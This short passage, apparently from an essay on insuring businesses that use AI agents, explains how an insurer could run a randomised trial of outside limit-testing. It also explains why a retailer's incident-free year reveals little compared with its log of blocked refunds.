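A larger sample wouldn't remove confounding. Researchers would have to assign something at random, which an insurer is well placed to do. It could offer a randomly chosen half of its customers with AI agents a free outside test of the limits on their agents, such as refund limits, and then compare the claims of everyone who got the offer with the claims of everyone who didn't. Including customers who declined would make the effect look smaller, but it would keep the comparison fair.

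In the meantime, the retailer can't learn much from its own incident history. Its chance of a year without an incident is 98% if its yearly risk is 2%, and 99% if good controls have cut that risk to 1%, so it should expect a clean year either way. It will learn more from its log of blocked refunds, which may grow every week.
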